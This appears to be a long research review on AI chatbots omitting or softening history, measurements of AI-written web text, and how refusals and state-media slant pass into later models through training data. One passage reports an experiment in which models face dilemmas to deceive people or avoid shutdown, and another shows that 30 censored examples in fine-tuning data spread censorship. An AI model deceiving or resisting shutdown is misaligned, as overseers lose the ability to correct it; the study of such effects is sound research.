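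In *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They then compared the 666 answers with accounts by experts. Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the experts only about half the time.

The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70 per cent of Bard's and ChatGPT's English answers were accurate. They were also usually right about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. Accuracy fell for less familiar events, such as the pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar. This fits the expectation that models handle rare topics worse than common ones.

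Some errors made a fact vaguer rather than replacing it with a false one. Asked how many Jews were murdered at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The range includes the established figure, but it would lead a reader to think that historians know much less than they do. Makhortykh and colleagues collected these answers in September 2023 and asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so the percentages do not describe current models. They are more useful for comparing famous events with obscure ones.

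AI summaries can also preserve detail. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) had a GPT model summarise newspaper reports of violence in the Colombian conflict, then compared the summaries with a public dataset on the conflict. The dataset records one death only as a number, but the summary names Adinson de Jesús Baquero Valencia, a 17-year-old who died in San Pablo, allegedly in a bombing by the air force and the police.

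Both sources give the place, the armed group and the 11 deaths for an attack by FARC guerrillas on El Carmen de Atrato in August 2000. The summary adds that the attack destroyed a police station, a bank and part of a church. The project also found events missing from the public dataset.

The task helps explain the difference from the Ukrainian results. In Colombia, the researchers gave the model a newspaper report and it only had to extract the contents, whereas in the Ukrainian test the user gave it only a question. Summaries like the Colombian ones could add to the record if someone published them, because they put names and places from old newspapers into searchable text.

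### One historian's questions about *Der Giftpilz*

An AI can leave out different things each time it is asked about the same subject. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. The exact publication date matters to historians because the persecution of Jews escalated that year, culminating in the November pogrom.

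In the first session, ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the book's author. Streicher published it, but Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After a correction, ChatGPT said that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had mentioned the book in his diary. Waddington checked and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third session, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource, which was a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher.

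The diary entry is the clearest case of loss. In the first session, ChatGPT gave a reference to a real source that might otherwise have taken days to find. Someone who used only the later session would have had a reason to stop looking, even though the entry had not changed. The reversal might have happened because models choose their words partly at random, or because the product was updated between sessions.

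Waddington knew the subject well enough to catch the mistakes, but a student probably would not. The account covers only a handful of sessions and gives no error rate. It also describes successes, including a lead to Japanese foreign ministry records that were new to the historian.

In a simpler test in June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models about effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous methods, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively. A newer model also omitted them in March 2026. When challenged, the original four supplied the missing material at once, so they had evidently learned about Indigenous forestry. Adding more pages on the subject to the training corpus therefore might not solve the problem.

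### Where chatbots did better than search

Chatbots can also give readers a fuller picture than a page of links would. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

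The researchers put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 responses (7 per cent), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15 per cent) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

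The AI summaries above search results corrected most of the false stories, but they did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries were usually right, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links.

The two failure rates measure different things. A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, even if most of the others did. A chatbot avoided complete failure if it raised a doubt anywhere in its answer. Counting the muddled answers as failures too would raise the chatbots' rate to about a quarter. Neither rate measures what a reader would have believed afterwards.

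Even so, the test is good evidence that putting a model between readers and sources doesn't always narrow what they learn. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about cases in which the only correction of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and explained it in English. An English-speaking reader would probably have missed that page in an ordinary search.

The result may not hold for older or more obscure events. These stories were a few months old at most, and NewsGuard had already investigated them. In separate research that Abu-Fadel reports, models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 per cent of the rest.

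### When a shorter answer is a loss

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. A one-sentence account of the Kyshtym disaster could say that a waste tank exploded and officials kept it secret, but omit the names of the villages, the type of waste and the later research. A reader would still know what happened and who concealed it. The reader could learn less from three paragraphs that describe only "a serious industrial accident".

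Omissions are easier to miss in some formats than in others. A structured data record has fields for particular facts, so a missing cause or death toll leaves a visible blank, whereas a museum label can read well without either. That may be part of why Ortu and colleagues found records more accurate than labels, although both leave little room for explanation.

An AI answer can also mislead by putting a caveat too late. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The answer attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. Anyone who copied only the opening into an article would have repeated the falsehood without the warning.

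*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) argues that deciding whether an omission counts as erasure requires knowing its social and historical context, including who suffers from it and whether it continues an older pattern. For example, leaving one group out of a list of a famine's victims might only save space, but it could also continue a pattern of erasure if a government spent decades denying that the group had suffered.

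An omission that is harmless in one answer can matter when many answers share it, because readers who don't find a village's name in one account are then less likely to find it in another. Researchers could measure this risk by having historians and models summarise the same documents at the same length, much as Abdulhai and colleagues compared two sets of revisions. The researchers could then check whether the models' summaries omit the same details as one another more often than the historians' summaries do.

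## How much model-written text reaches the web and later training data?

Estimates of the model-written share of English-language web pages in the summer of 2026 range from a tenth to about a third, depending on how researchers count. The surveys don't sort pages by historical topic. They also cover only existing text, so they can't show whether refusals have reduced the number of web pages about an event.

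### Two counts of the same web

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text in training corpora. They chose 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and used a program called Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI). In the July 2026 crawl, 10 per cent of the sampled pages scored at least 0.2, the researchers' cutoff.

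Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published after that, the share was 35 per cent. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl have a date in their code, so this figure comes from at most 1,500 pages, which are not a random sample. News sites and blogs usually date their posts, but a museum's page about a massacre may have no date.

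Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages, corrected for the detectors' mistakes, and estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8 per cent. That is more than three times the Pew figure for the previous month, although both teams used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl.

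Visokay and colleagues criticise the Pew study for not correcting detector errors, but correction explains little of the gap. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages and catches 72 per cent of AI pages, roughly what the two studies report for Open Pangram. If it flags 10 per cent of all pages, the true share is about 13 per cent:

(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

More of the gap probably comes from how each team prepared the pages and set the detector. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which ruled out about 42 per cent of Common Crawl's captures. They also used a looser detector setting. Their detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, compared with about 1 per cent in the Pew study, so it probably caught more real AI text too.

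Both studies found a steady rise. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### How new pages have changed

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new material. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used the earliest saved copy of one page per website. By mid-2025, about 35 per cent of the sites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The match with Pew's 35 per cent is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers dated pages spanning more than three and a half years.

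The researchers also tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text. At least 60 per cent of the US adults they surveyed agreed with each one. For each belief, they calculated a monthly measure and checked whether it changed with the AI share.

| Belief about the spread of AI text | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | Held |
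| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Held |
| False claims become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | Failed |
| Pages cite fewer outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | Failed |
| Pages become longer but emptier | How much software could compress the text | −0.02 | Failed |
| Writing styles become uniform | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | Failed |

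Pairs of AI pages scored an average of 0.070 for similarity in meaning, and pairs of other pages scored 0.053, on a scale where identical pages score 1. The gap in tone was larger. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages.

The monthly correlations are weak evidence of cause, since anything else that changed steadily over those three years would produce them too. Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids that problem, but businesses may use AI more than other publishers do, and sales copy is repetitive and cheerful whether or not AI writes it. The similarity test also compares pages on unrelated subjects, so it can't show whether accounts of the same massacre are becoming more alike.

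The result on false claims offers only limited reassurance about history. With 33 monthly samples, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The fact-checkers also judged only the claims a page made, so a page that called a massacre "a tragic incident" and left out the perpetrators could pass.

### How detectors work and what they miss

Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, another widely used detector, needs no such examples. It measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. It then divides the result by a baseline from a pair of models, so that an unusual subject alone doesn't make a text look human.

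This method can mistake famous texts for AI output. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) used Binoculars to find websites written mostly by models, and their system wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. Such texts appear often in training data, which makes their words highly predictable to models. Well-known treaties and speeches might cause the same error.

Error rates vary widely with the detector and the text. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of bilingual pages from the same period, and it caught only 36 per cent of AI text in a test on languages other than English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers and reported false-alarm rates of 0.1 per cent for Binoculars and over 99 per cent for some simpler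 methods.

The free detectors are worse at catching text from newer models. He and Govindan's system missed every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, although a commercial Pangram detector did well on a sample of recent AI pages. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had leading models rewrite passages of scientific papers. When set to allow one false alarm per thousand, the open detector from the Pew study caught about a quarter of the prose passages.

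Detectors disagree most about edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of human-written abstracts that a model had refined, while GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. A system designed by He and Govindan to exclude polished human writing flagged no more than three of 328 sites with such writing.

A model can soften an account by changing only a few words. If it changes "soldiers shot the villagers" to "villagers lost their lives" and leaves the rest of the page alone, the page contains almost no model-written text for a detector to find. The surveys could therefore miss some of the edits that matter most for contested history.

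### Is AI text common where people write about history?

Universities and public bodies publish much of the careful writing on contested history, and both large surveys found less AI text on these institutions' sites than on commercial ones.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
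| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The Pew figures for .edu and .gov are no higher than the detector's false-alarm rate, so these sites may contain almost no AI text. But both domains belong mostly to American institutions, so the table is poor evidence about institutions elsewhere, such as a Polish archive or an Indian university.

Visokay and colleagues also grouped sites by how many links they receive from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A village history society's site would probably fall into that group, and might hold some of the few pages about a local atrocity.

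The society's own pages may be less affected than the group average suggests. He and Govindan found that few personal and organisational sites were written mostly by models. About 80 per cent of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 per cent of the others. In one network, 18 sites that shared an advertising account had published over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life.

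The closest thing to a breakdown by topic comes from a study of newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 186,000 articles from summer 2025 and found AI use in 9.1 per cent. The rate was 27.7 per cent for weather but only 5.3 per cent for religion and 4.3 per cent for conflict and war. These articles mostly concern current events, so they are an imperfect guide to AI use in writing about the past.

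Two other results from the newspaper study are less reassuring. Articles in languages other than English had a rate of 31 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for English. Opinion pieces in three leading national papers were about six times as likely to contain AI text as those papers' news articles. Politicians and other guest writers often use opinion pages to argue about the past.

None of these studies breaks its figures down by historical topic, so they don't show what share of pages about, say, the Armenian genocide is AI-written. A researcher could estimate that share by searching Common Crawl for the names of selected events and running an AI-text detector on the pages found.

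### When a refusal changes what people publish

A refusal in a private chat can affect what's on the web only if it leads the user to publish less or publish something different. Most people who ask a chatbot about an event never intended to publish anything, so most refusals probably have no effect on the web.

Some users might give up on a page they had planned, which could show up as a drop in overall output. He and Govindan examined sites that had published regularly before ChatGPT. Compared with before its release, sites not written mostly by models had a median of 0.7 times as many newly archived pages, while mostly machine-written sites had 2.3 times as many. The decline might reflect lost search traffic or changes in how the Internet Archive collects pages. The sites came from searches for how-to guides, and nothing connects the drop to refusals.

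Researchers could learn more by asking people to write about a contested event, randomly giving them a model that answers or one that refuses, and comparing the finished articles. Any effect is likely to be largest among users of Chinese models, since other models refused less than 5 per cent of factual requests in the audits.

### When people publish softened copy

Softened answers reach the web more directly because people can paste them into articles. Researchers have separately measured how much AI text is online and how often models soften history. Combining the two gives a rough sense of scale. If 24 per cent of pages about an event contained AI text, and the AI accounts on those pages failed at the rates Ortu and colleagues found for neutral prompts (10.6 to 31.6 per cent), about 3 to 8 per cent of all pages on the event would contain a poor AI account.

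This calculation assumes that AI text is as common in writing about history as elsewhere and that nobody corrects it before publication. Both assumptions probably raise the estimate, but leaving out articles that people write themselves after reading a softened answer lowers it. The net loss also depends on what the AI pages replace, because people write distorted history without AI too.

Even a careful writer can pick up softened text from a source. Russell and colleagues describe a local news article that the detector labelled as human-written, although it contained an AI-generated quotation that a source had probably supplied. An embassy's AI-written statement on a disputed anniversary could enter the news in the same way. Readers would seldom know, since only seven of 200 AI-flagged articles in the study disclosed any AI use.

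The writing on many established sites seems to have changed. Of 34,172 sites with pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, He and Govindan found a marked shift towards machine-like text on 14 per cent. When they shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1 per cent showed such a shift.

### From the web to a corpus, and around it

Search engines screen out some AI text before readers see it. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, the marketing firm Graphite found that AI wrote about half of new online articles but only 14 per cent of those that ranked in Google Search. Crawlers also collect pages that rank poorly, so a training corpus can include text that few people read.

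Ordinary quality filters may not remove model-written text. He and Govindan classified a site only if 15 of its pages passed the filter from Dolma, a public training corpus. That filter rejects pages with too much repetition or too few common words, and fluent model-written text has neither fault. Of the sites that met this requirement and were first archived in the first half of 2025, 25 per cent were mostly model-written.

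The AI share of a corpus also differs from the AI share of pages in a single crawl. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30 per cent of pages with at least 300 words but on only 15 per cent of the shortest pages they studied, so AI pages probably account for a larger share of words than of pages. Combining crawls from many years lowers the AI share, because the older crawls contain hardly any AI text.

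Developers can also have a model write training text for them, for example by rewriting existing web pages. Web surveys miss this text unless someone publishes it. It is also the most direct way for refusals to affect a later model. If a developer requests a million passages on world history and the model declines to write those about one massacre, the new data will not cover that massacre unless the developer notices the gap and fills it.

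## Do later models inherit refusals and omissions from the text they train on?

Models take on the slant of their training text, and developers can make a model refuse more by putting refusals into that text. There is much less evidence that softened or missing accounts on ordinary web pages lead a later model to leave out part of an event, which the loop requires. The best-documented case of slanted text reaching models involves government-controlled news, written by people rather than AI.

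### State media in a public corpus

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough investigation. It combines six studies that trace Chinese state news from web pages into training text and then into models' answers.

The researchers began with CulturaX, a public training corpus with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared each document with news articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's study app. According to a page on the project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they split the text into five-word sequences and counted a document as a match if its similarity to the state text was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would need to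 share about 20 of them.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is roughly 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share of the corpus. The rate was highest, at 24 per cent, among documents that mention the party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* found that only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Many of the other pages had probably reposted the material, so a developer who blocked the known sites would miss most of the matching documents. However, the test measures shared wording rather than opinion, so a critical article that quoted a state report at length could also match.

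AI companies rarely publish their training corpora, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media and asked them to continue. The models came close to the original ending 3 to 10 per cent of the time. The researchers report that this rate was at least as high as for general web text. This suggests that the phrases appeared repeatedly in the models' training text, but it doesn't show that they changed the models' answers to other questions.

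Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's website. But the researchers gave the newer models clearer instructions and let them write longer replies, which may explain part of the increase.

### What extra training changed

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on scripted state news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. They asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining. If the added text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

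In *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China in roughly 80 per cent of comparisons. All three kinds of text shifted the answers in China's favour, but scripted news shifted them most and general web text least, so some of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general.

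*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, gives the model's answers to one question asked in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model called China "an autocratic country" with power concentrated in the central government. After the extra training, the model denied this and called China "a democratic country".

The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The 6,400 articles also came at the end of training, and the researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more. In an ordinary training run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others.

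The shift also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. So slanted text in one language can affect people who never read that language.

### The same question in different languages

If commercial models had learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, gives a figure of 52.8 per cent for questions about other countries, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

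The pattern also held for 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. Language models used as judges rated the Chinese version as favouring the Chinese government nearly 75 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 per cent for GPT-4o.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked about 135 political questions per country, in English and in the local language. In countries with the least press freedom, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent in countries with good press freedom. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

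This last result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that affect the text available in their languages, and developers may do less post-training in some languages than in others. The researchers say they have no evidence that AI companies meant to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind.

### One language in two scripts

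When researchers compare Chinese with English, a translated question may not mean exactly the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) reduced this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by comparing Chinese written in Simplified and Traditional characters. Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. A question can keep the same words and grammar in both scripts, but each version will resemble different parts of the training corpus.

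The researchers asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects and 491 ordinary nouns, ten times each. They also trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia from mainland China, from those in Chinese Wikipedia. When prompted in Chinese, four of the seven models gave answers resembling Baidu Baike's articles significantly more often in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones.

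One pair of ChatGPT answers shows how this can lead to omission. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, and ended with "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass detention camps and genocide. The model had evidently learned about the camps, but it left them out when the question resembled mainland writing. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such large differences are.

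Refusals did not follow the same pattern. Across the seven models, Chinese prompts produced 9,835 refusals in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified. Many concerned sexual terms, but the totals are not evidence that the models learned to refuse from censored text.

This work builds on a comparison by Yang and Roberts (2021), which Ahmed and colleagues summarise. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike and on Chinese Wikipedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The two sets of embeddings associated very different adjectives with concepts that the Communist Party censors.

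Word embeddings receive no post-training, so nobody could have taught these to avoid a subject. The differences must have come mainly from the encyclopedias, although Baidu Baike and Wikipedia differ in more than censorship. Company policy probably also affects chatbots, given the gap Pan and Xu found between Chinese and American models.

### From slanted text to missing facts

The six studies by Waight and colleagues measure how favourable an answer is, not which facts it contains. A model could praise a government and still report how many people its soldiers killed, or criticise it and omit the number. The studies also reveal little about refusals. In the repeat of the 37-country test, the researchers excluded every question that a model refused. *Cross-National Audit* puts the share of questions refused at 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

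State news may also affect models more strongly than AI-written web pages. Officials script it centrally and many sites repeat the same phrases, which makes them easier for a model to memorise. Chatbots word their answers differently for different users. Those answers may still omit the same fact, but an omission leaves no phrase to memorise, so a later model would learn it only from how rarely the fact appears. If most pages about a massacre don't name the army unit responsible, a model will usually describe the massacre without naming it. It might still name the unit when a user asks directly, if enough other pages do.

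Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide some of the clearest evidence that model-written text can change a later model. They trained medium-sized models from scratch on text that included documents other models had written about how AI systems behave. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then gave the new models dilemmas in which an AI system could, for example, deceive people or avoid being shut down.

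Without the added documents, the base model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised this to 51 per cent, while documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 per cent. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training, but the harm from the bad ones did not. Adding good examples worked better than removing most discussion of AI from the corpus, which lowered the rate only to 31 per cent.

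The experiment supports the general mechanism, but its conditions were much more favourable to it than those on the open web. The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each question in the main set. Softened accounts of a massacre would be far more scattered and would compete with better ones. The experiment also tested an AI system's choices, and learning to choose an action may work differently from learning or forgetting a historical fact.

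### When independent sources leave the corpus

A corpus can also leave out accounts that are still online. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run media from the FineWeb training corpora. They separated outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from those that governments control, such as Russia's RT.

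Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of these English-language pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers blocked crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. A model using the newer crawls would therefore be trained on a larger share of government accounts even if governments had published nothing extra.

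State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, so most of what a model learns about an event in English comes from elsewhere. The controlled group includes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia because the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified their parent agency in 2025. Under the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media matter more in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages in the corpus and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones. More than half of the Uyghur pages from state media came from controlled outlets, but that group includes American-funded services as well as Chinese ones. Because there are so few other pages, one outlet could noticeably change what a model learns by dropping a subject or blocking crawlers.

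Some organisations now seem to publish text so that models will train on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites investigations of the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently for this purpose. The model's developers responded by filtering state propaganda out of their Russian-language text, so the slant of a corpus depends partly on what developers choose to remove.

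### Refusals before post-training

Developers normally teach refusal during post-training, but some base models refuse harmful requests even before that stage. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave three small base models 100 harmful requests and counted replies that began with a stock refusal. The base models refused an average of 48 per cent of the requests, compared with 90 per cent for their chatbot versions.

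Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. They might have learned this wording from ChatGPT conversations posted online. If so, refusals would already have passed from one company's model to another's through the web.

The third model, LLaMA 1, makes this explanation less convincing because it also refused about half of the requests, even though Meta trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were shorter and blunter, and it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. People wrote such replies online long before chatbots existed. A base model that continues a conversation between a user and an assistant may refuse because a refusal is a plausible next line. ChatGPT's text may have affected the wording of later models' refusals more than their frequency.

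Critics also objected that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 might not be pure base models. Alibaba reported using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text for the next version, Qwen2, and mixing in examples of an assistant following instructions. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Refusals in these models could therefore come from the companies' own data rather than the web. The researchers accepted this as a limitation.

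Other tests from the same period confirm that base models can refuse, but the rate depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia, an open model trained on a public corpus from before ChatGPT, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests after a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. All these tests used harmful requests, so they don't show whether base models decline questions about history.

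A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that refusals in pretraining text can carry over into a finished chatbot. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a small model on different mixtures of text. One version learned from harmless web pages and safer rewrites of mildly harmful ones. Another also learned from invented dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request and explains why.

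The researchers then gave both versions the usual post-training, followed by further training on school mathematics, which often weakens a model's safety behaviour. The version without the dialogues complied with 33.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 25.1 per cent for the version with them, so the effect of the refusals in the pretraining text lasted through later training.

Despite this caution, the safety-trained model didn't appear to refuse more of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects than the standard model did, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest drawback. The researchers also wrote the refusals for this purpose and matched them to harmful requests, whereas refusals that users happen to post online would be rarer and less consistent.

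*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests similar refusal dialogues at different points in pretraining. If commercial developers adopt this method, a base model's refusal will be even weaker evidence that the model learned from leaked chatbot text.

### Inheritance through synthetic data

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, a process called distillation, which could pass on the larger model's refusals and evasions.

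In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in DeepSeek's models. They collected 10,030 questions on Chinese political subjects that the R1 model censored but three American models would answer. In 97 per cent of cases, R1 gave a stock answer praising or defending China instead of refusing openly. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times" and gave none of the history.

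DeepSeek had trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. When Naseh and colleagues put the same questions to these models, the models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of their answers. They inherited almost none of R1's censorship, probably because DeepSeek's examples contained few political questions, although the researchers did not examine the examples. A model can learn mathematics from a censored model without also learning to censor topics such as Tiananmen Square.

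The researchers got the opposite result when they added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a version of Qwen on the mixture. The new model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5 per cent). It also censored its answers more often on other Chinese political subjects.

Open refusals transferred even more easily than stock answers. With ten added examples, the censorship rate was 82 per cent when the examples used R1's stock answers and 98.5 per cent when they all used the same refusal. Identical wording is probably easier for a model to learn.

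The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. However, the 30 examples made up about 3 per cent of a very small dataset, and training repeated that dataset five times. The same number of refusals in a pretraining corpus of billions of pages would almost certainly have no visible effect.

Synthetic data can therefore pass on a refusal efficiently, but only if the developer's requests involve the subject and nobody removes the bad answers. Companies do train successive generations of models this way. Alibaba, for example, used Qwen models to write training text for Qwen2. Such inheritance is one possible cause of the rise in state-aligned answers across the Qwen image-reading models.

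### A lynching postcard becomes a conversation

When developers have a model rewrite web pages for training, the rewrites can drop details. Maini and colleagues used such rewriting to make pretraining text safer. They scored pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and had a Llama model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They chose rewriting over deletion to keep historical and scientific facts, citing the Holocaust as an example.

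Their paper includes the start of one rewrite. The original web page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption. The rewrite turns it into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.

| Detail | Original page | Printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Lynching | Lynching |
| Date | 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
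| Victims | Three Black people | "some people" |
| Scene | Two bodies hanging, one on the ground | People hanging from trees |
| Postcards | Popular souvenirs in the United States | A postcard, with no mention of souvenirs |
| Cause | Not stated | Racism and a lack of respect for difference |
| Perpetrators | Not stated | "some people in our country" |

The trees are an addition, since the original caption does not mention them. The paper omits the end of the conversation, so the parent may supply some of the missing facts there.

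The rewrite adds a useful general explanation of why lynchings happened, which the original caption lacks. A model trained on the conversation could learn that racism was a cause. But unless the missing facts appear later, it could not learn from this text that a lynching took place in Duluth.

The effect on the corpus depends partly on whether the original page stays in it. In a step-by-step comparison, Maini and colleagues start with only the pages that scored 0 and then add the rewrites, which suggests that the rewrites replace the originals. In another mixture, they insert a warning marker into unsafe raw text, so at least some of the original text remains. A rewrite that replaces the original leaves the corpus with one fewer detailed account, while a rewrite kept alongside the original adds context with little loss.

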